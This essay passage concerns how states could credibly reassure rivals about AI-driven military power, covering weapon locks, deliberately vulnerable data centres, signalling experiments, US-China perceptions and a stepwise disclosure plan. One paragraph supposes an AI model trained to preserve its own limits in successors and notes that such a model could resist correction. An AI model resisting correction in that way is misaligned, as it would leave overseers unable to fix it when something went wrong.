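Both sides would have reason to deceive the program. The owner could fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and the enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side might push for conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. The lock would also have to withstand tampering, since engineers might replace a restricted chip with an unrestricted one during a war. Even a secure lock would restrain the owner only if it had few ordinary weapons to use instead.

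Armed forces already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. These locks can stop a rogue officer but not the government, which has the codes. A lock that limits a weapon to defensive use would have to restrict the government too.

A limit based on location would be easier to build because the weapon would only have to detect its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American long-range nuclear missile, that disables itself if it enters an adversary's airspace. But such a missile could not be used to retaliate, so its owner would lose part of its deterrent. Location limits seem better suited to new AI-controlled drones.

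"Defence" is also hard to define. Aarne and Petrie suggest training the AI in an autonomous drone to refuse offensive actions, but they are unsure whether strikes on an enemy's weapons inside the enemy's own territory should count as defensive. Some purely defensive weapons would also alarm a nuclear-armed rival. Good enough interceptors, even if they fired only at incoming missiles, would protect a state from retaliation after it had started a war by other means, so a believable promise of restraint would have to limit missile defences as well.

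### Leaving AI facilities open to attack

In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller mentions a stranger form of reassurance, leaving AI facilities vulnerable on purpose. A government could keep its most powerful systems in a few known places, without bunkers or backups. A rival that could still destroy them next year would have less reason to do so today.

In the running example, a rival sees a 20 per cent risk of aggression. It attacks because it would lose 20 on average by holding back and only 10 by attacking. Suppose instead that it can wait and still attack, at a loss of 10, if it sees aggression coming. If it has a 60 per cent chance of seeing this in time, its average loss against an aggressive sender falls from 100 to 46. Its expected loss from waiting is then 9.2, which is less than 10, so it waits.

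But an undefended target is also easier to attack immediately. If removing the defences cut the cost of an attack from 10 to 6, the rival would wait only if its chance of a timely warning was at least about 75 per cent. Leaving a site undefended could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, unless the rival could also see what was happening inside.

Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough. Its AI industry is large, has spare capacity and belongs mostly to private companies. The rival must also believe that it could do enough damage to deter misbehaviour. A few nuclear warheads can do that, but a strike on a data centre would achieve little if the weights were also stored elsewhere.

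A site left undefended to reassure one rival is also exposed to attack by others. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the Iran war led the United Arab Emirates to rethink a 5-gigawatt project, one of the biggest outside the United States. Smaller, hardened sites will replace a single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). This is a sensible response to Iran, but it is the opposite of deliberate vulnerability. The attacks also show a risk of keeping chips abroad as a deposit, since a third country could destroy them even if nobody had broken a promise.

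### Copies, successors and inventions

A hidden second project could defeat any of these measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cover every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. At 40 per cent of their full speed, 16 H100s would need about 50 years to perform 10^25 operations, which is too slow for frontier training. But if they could run a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, that copy could carry out about seven attacks a day at the rate in the earlier table. So a rival could rule out a second frontier training project far more easily than a second copy of the weights.

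The next model might also lack the current one's limits. A model trained to respect other countries' sovereignty could still help engineers build a successor without that limit. A developer could try to train each model to help only with successors that share its limits, but developers cannot yet make even one model refuse reliably. Patell and Guest warn that a model that preserved its own limits could be harder to correct if something went wrong. The method could also lock in bad principles.

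Hardware limits should survive a change of model better, because they apply to whatever runs on the chip. A state could escape them by making new chips without the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually, which would give other states a chance to react.

Inventions are harder to contain. Suppose a model designs a cheap sensor for counting fish, and a navy discovers that it can also find submarines. The navy could keep using the sensor even if the host seized every AI chip, and the rival could lose the submarines that protect it from conquest. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep its models away from a lot of useful science. Aarne and Petrie think a rival could rule out such inventions only by monitoring a country's entire research effort. They add that this may not be as impossible as it sounds if AI systems on guaranteed chips eventually do most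 of the research.

### The price in security and sovereignty

A government that accepts such limits gives others power over it. A host country could spy on the chips in its territory, and a foreign keyholder could threaten to switch chips off unless it got a trade concession. Patell and Guest worry that once a state can make binding promises, its adversaries will press it to make more, including unreasonable ones. They think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they find it far from obvious that it should.

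A government would give up less under weaker limits, and they could still be enough. If they halved an aggressive sender's chance of success, the rival in the running example would no longer have a reason to attack. A government might achieve this by putting location limits on its new drones and keeping a large share of its chips abroad, while retaining its nuclear deterrent and its own keys. But the rival would have to believe that the limits worked, and the foreign chips would be a much weaker hostage if the model weights had been copied.

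## Checking whether the rival believes it

A sender cannot find out whether its reassurance has worked just by asking the rival. The rival may believe the reassurance but deny it to get more concessions, or may pretend to believe it so that the sender lowers its guard. When Russia dismissed what experts found at Georgia's Lugar Center, outsiders could not tell whether its officials really doubted the findings.

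The absence of an attack is also poor evidence that the rival believes the reassurance, because the rival may never have planned one. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, then steal what they could and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control what an American company had built.

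### Students who would not trust a good signal

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know who is restrained and can ask the receivers what they believe. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game for money at Purdue University. In each game, a computer paired players at random and assigned each one a type, restrained or aggressive. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was restrained, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After seeing the partner's first move, players guessed the partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations.

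Costlier signals were more informative, as Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, restrained players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals. When it was worth twice as much as the second, they sent nearly 85 per cent. If half the players were restrained, those shares correspond to likelihood ratios of less than 1.5 and about 5.5. Players' trust also rose more after a costlier signal.

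Many players still did not cooperate. Even when each had a two-in-three chance of facing a restrained partner, pairs of restrained players cooperated in the second round at most 54 per cent of the time. When the chance was one in three, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. In games where a restrained player should have cooperated in the first round, 43 per cent refused. They earned less as a result. In one version, refusing earned 65 cents on average, while cooperating would have earned 91. Those who refused also judged their partners less accurately, guessing correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. A sender should therefore expect even a good signal to move a rival less than Bayes' rule implies.

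### Hawks, allies and old promises

The people a sender most needs to convince may be the hardest to persuade. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals changed the minds of doves, who needed reassurance least, more than those of hawks, which widened the gap between the two groups. A sender that tracked only average opinion in the rival country could therefore see it improve while the advocates of an attack did not change their minds.

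A record of keeping promises helps make a state's assurances believable. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents imagined advising the US government in 2025, when China was demanding that it recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands run by Japan. The survey varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam. Respondents who read that China had kept the deal trusted its assurances more and were about 13 per cent less willing to resist its demand. Chinese military superiority made the assurances less believable, but it did not noticeably weaken the effect of a good record. This result is mildly encouraging for a state whose AI is making it stronger, although superiority around a few islands is much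 less than a decisive strategic advantage.

A broken promise damages a rival's credibility more than a friend's. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) asked 1,515 American adults in May 2024 to imagine a massive military build-up by either China or Japan in the 2030s. Some respondents also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This cut the share who thought they would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan the fall was 5 points, which could have been chance. China may therefore have a reason to keep its word to protect its reputation in America. But if America's allies are as forgiving of America as Americans are of Japan, China cannot count on them to punish a broken American promise.

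### How far respondents stand in for leaders

None of these players or respondents had to answer for a country's survival. Yoder and Haynes argue that leaders are probably more rational than students, which would make leaders more responsive to signals than the experiment suggests. But their students were mostly economics majors and probably understood the game better than most people would. Cebul and colleagues cite evidence that elites are more patient than the public and better at thinking through an opponent's choices. They got similar results when they repeated their analysis on the respondents who most resembled policymakers. Kertzer reviewed 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both elites and the public, and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

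These effects probably run in the same direction for leaders, but they may differ in size. Leaders also rarely decide alone. In a large experiment, Kertzer and co-authors found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's willingness to fight than individuals did, and revised them less after receiving new information. If groups judge reassurance in the same way, a cabinet could be harder to convince than any of its members. None of the experiments was about AI, and all the respondents described so far were in the United States.

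Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek used matching surveys in China and the United States to test perspective-taking, a common remedy for mistrust in which people try to see a situation as the other side does. They found that scholars had overstated its benefits and that it could backfire, making the other side seem more frightening, when people felt that the other side threatened their identity or goals. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a study of US-Chinese competition, reaches a similar conclusion. American observers tend to assume that Chinese leaders think as they do, while Chinese observers tend to view the United States as an adversary. Abbe still considers perspective-taking necessary, but wants the US government to combine it with other ways of understanding Chinese decisions.

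### What each capital has seen in the other's AI

The assessments that Chinese and American leaders read are secret, so the public evidence comes mostly from officials, legislators and advocates. This evidence suggests that each side often interprets the other's commercial decisions as strategic.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Donald Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. In April a US House committee described DeepSeek as a profound threat to national security, citing its handling of Americans' data, its censorship and its suspected use of restricted chips.

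American analysts disagree about what China wants from AI. Some conclude from the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 that China cares more about applications than about superintelligence. The plan aims to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 70 per cent of its target market by 2027. Others note that the head of Alibaba named superintelligence as his company's goal a month after the plan came out. The two views are compatible, since a government and a company can want different things. In Yoder's more general account of this difficulty, a receiver often cannot tell which issue motivated an act, and an aggressive sender will claim that its unfriendly acts concern something the receiver cares little about.

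Chinese officials have had similar trouble with American chips. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy export rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the *Financial Times* reported that some Chinese leaders had found the remarks insulting. China also wanted to protect its own chipmakers, so the insult was probably not the only reason.

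On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing calls in Congress for chips that could report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. Location tracking is also one of the basic tools for verifying how countries use AI chips, so a safeguard that one side finds reassuring may look like espionage to the other.

In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The programme covers energy, medicine and materials as well as national security, but a Chinese analyst would find it hard to ignore a comparison with the project that built the first atomic bombs. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate what advanced AI will do for its armed forces.

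### Between gullibility and fixed suspicion

In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. The political scientist Ole Holsti later studied Dulles's public statements and found that Dulles attributed friendlier Soviet behaviour to weakness rather than better intentions, so even a troop cut confirmed his suspicions.

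An analyst can catch this mistake with arithmetic. In the running example, the rival has a 78 per cent chance of seeing the reassuring signal, which should lower its estimate of the risk of aggression to 7.7 per cent, and a 22 per cent chance of not seeing it, which should raise the estimate to 64 per cent. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average 20 per cent, which is where the rival started. If an analyst's estimate would rise whichever happened, the analyst is not learning from the evidence. Writing down both estimates before the rival acts makes this mistake harder to hide.

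The experiments suggest other precautions. Some analysts could judge an act without knowing which country did it, since people forgive allies more easily. Each official could also record an estimate before the meeting, because groups revise their views less than individuals do. Jackson, in *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, suggests that when China does something Americans dislike, they should ask how much it is responding to US actions.

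A sense of power can also make decision-makers see more threats. *The Damocles Delusion* reports evidence of this from Russian elites, an American experiment and US diplomatic documents from the Cold War. Officials in the country that leads in AI might therefore be harder to reassure than officials in its weaker rival.

A government can guard against being too trusting by limiting how much it risks on a favourable judgement of its rival. Officials who took the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention as proof of good faith would have been badly wrong. A government that now thinks it doesn't need to attack its rival's data centres can still keep its submarines at sea and its intelligence officers at work.

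### Rules of thumb and mixed messages

The first of Mueller's three rules of thumb for reassurance is that reputations change slowly. A suspicious audience can nearly always find words or actions that fit what it already believes, and when a country's words and actions conflict, the audience will usually give more weight to the actions. Holding back on AI may not make a country look much safer, even though racing hard for it makes the country look more threatening.

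His second rule, which underlies his doubts about undefended data centres, is that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. His last rule is that rewards such as trade and shared technology, which a sender can also withdraw, work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well, and when neither would gain much by breaking the arrangement.

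Measures that make sense on their own can conflict. A government cannot both harden its data centres against attack and leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may make the rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. Mueller finds fewer drawbacks in tools that trace a cyberattack to its source, since they help deter attacks without threatening anyone.

CSET calls sending several signals at once "multivalent signalling". Compatible messages from a government and its companies can make a commitment more credible, while contradictory ones confuse the receiver, as Lutnick's remarks about the H20 probably did. CSET also warns that American talk of "democratic AI" shows a commitment to civil liberties but can alienate partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

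A sender can look for such problems in advance. CSET recommends including costly signals in tabletop exercises and in dialogues with competitors. For example, retired American and Chinese officials could play through a planned announcement, and the Chinese side could explain what it would have told its leaders. They would not know what serving officials thought, but they might spot an insult or an alarming phrase.

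### When reassurance reveals too much

Reassurance can also backfire if a rival treats it as evidence of the sender's capabilities. Suppose Congress passed a law requiring fuller reports on secret weapons derived from AI. A Chinese analyst might conclude that the president now had less freedom to launch a surprise attack, but also that Congress had acted because such weapons were close to ready.

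The second conclusion can outweigh the first. In the running example, a rival that saw a 50 per cent chance of a decisive advantage expected to lose 10 by waiting, which was no more than it expected to lose by attacking. If the law lowers the rival's estimate of the risk of aggression from 20 to 15 per cent but raises its estimate of the chance of an advantage to 80 per cent, its expected loss from waiting rises to 12, and it attacks.

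Congress could reduce this danger by applying the rule to all secret weapons programmes and passing it in the annual defence bill, well before anyone expected such a weapon. The rival would learn less about AI from a broader rule, and the Pentagon would probably resist it harder. But a sudden law naming one technology would make the rival wonder what had prompted it.

### Osgood's method and the summer of 1963

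Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, worked out a way to send a series of reassuring signals without waiting for a treaty. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed what became known as GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. It works roughly like this:

1. The sender announces that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps.
2. It describes each step and its date in advance, and invites the rival to respond in whatever way it likes.
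3. It carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything, in a way that the rival can check.
4. It continues for some time without a response, but takes bigger risks only if the rival reciprocates.
5. It keeps enough force to retaliate throughout, and answers any aggression firmly but without escalating.

The announcement stops the rival from mistaking a concession for an accident or a sign of weakness. It also gives the sender something to lose, because everyone will notice if the sender fails to act. Svenn Lindskold and colleagues later tested parts of the method in laboratory games and found that players tended to get more cooperation in return when they announced cooperative moves and then made them.

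The best-known test of unilateral reassurance began on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University in Washington, President John F. Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Soviet stations soon stopped jamming the Voice of America. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July Nikita Khrushchev said he would accept a test ban that left out underground tests, and American, British and Soviet ministers signed a treaty to that effect on 5 August. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

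The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that these events supported the theory behind Osgood's method. Each side had answered the other's gestures, and tension had fallen. But Etzioni also noticed that both sides gave up little in the early steps. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and did not urgently need another. Khrushchev announced an end to the production of strategic bombers, which the Soviet Union was probably phasing out anyway.

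Several other causes could explain the thaw. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Khrushchev's quarrel with China was becoming an open break that July, which gave him a reason to seek better relations with the West, and a poor harvest left him short of grain. Two days before Kennedy spoke, he had also agreed to receive American and British negotiators, so the speech cannot have caused the talks.

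Kennedy's speech may still have helped them succeed. The jamming stopped and the newspapers printed the speech soon after he gave it, and neither the quarrel with China nor the harvest explains that timing very well. The speech probably sped up a change that both leaders already wanted. The arms race continued, and the Soviet Union built up its long-range missiles until they roughly matched America's.

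### A short sequence for AI

A modern version could start with software flaws. American officials already decide whether to report the flaws their agencies find or keep them for spying, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The president could announce that for three months the government would report every flaw its AI systems found in a published list of open-source programs, including Linux, within a week of finding it.

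The stakes are in the middle range that worked best in the laboratory. As with the flaws Anthropic reported in April, disclosure would deprive an aggressive government of weapons it wanted to keep. A restrained government would lose some intelligence but make its own hospitals and banks safer. China could count the reports but could not be sure the Americans had reported everything, so the signal would be useful but not conclusive.

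The government should then wait about three months before deciding on a larger step. In 1963 the hotline agreement took ten days and the treaty eight weeks, but negotiators had been working on a test ban for years. A year would be too long, given how quickly the models in the British tests improved. Meanwhile, officials should try to avoid contradicting the signal and give notice of any chip restrictions already on the way.

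American officials could write down in advance what they expected to see. The percentages here are invented.

| Sign during the waiting period | Chance if Chinese leaders believe the signal | Chance if they do not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foreign ministry welcomes the step | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| Chinese hackers withdraw from American power and water networks | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| China starts reporting flaws found by its own AI to foreign software maintainers | 30% | 5% | 6 |

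If the officials initially put the chance that Chinese leaders believed them at 20 per cent, a friendly statement alone would raise their estimate only to 26 per cent. A change in posture would be better evidence. American agencies say that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon has broken into the networks of US utilities to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. A real withdrawal from those networks would reduce China's ability to attack, but a fall in detected intrusions might only mean that the hackers had become better at hiding.

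A reciprocal step from China would raise the estimate to 60 per cent. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, which American analysts suspect gives Chinese spies an early look at them. If China passed flaws to foreign maintainers just as quickly, it would give up part of that advantage, and the United States could then try something larger, such as inviting Chinese engineers to test a monitoring device.

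If China did not reciprocate, the estimate would fall only to about 16 per cent, because even a government that believed the signal might be slow to act. The United States could therefore try two more small steps. After three failures in a row, the estimate would be about 9 per cent, and it would be sensible to stop offering new steps. The United States should stop sooner if China used the reported flaws to attack before maintainers could fix them, or if an aggressive China could exploit the next step to cause serious harm. It could still keep the steps it had already taken. Going back to hoarding flaws in Linux would make American hospitals and banks less safe and allow Chinese hawks to say they had been right all along.
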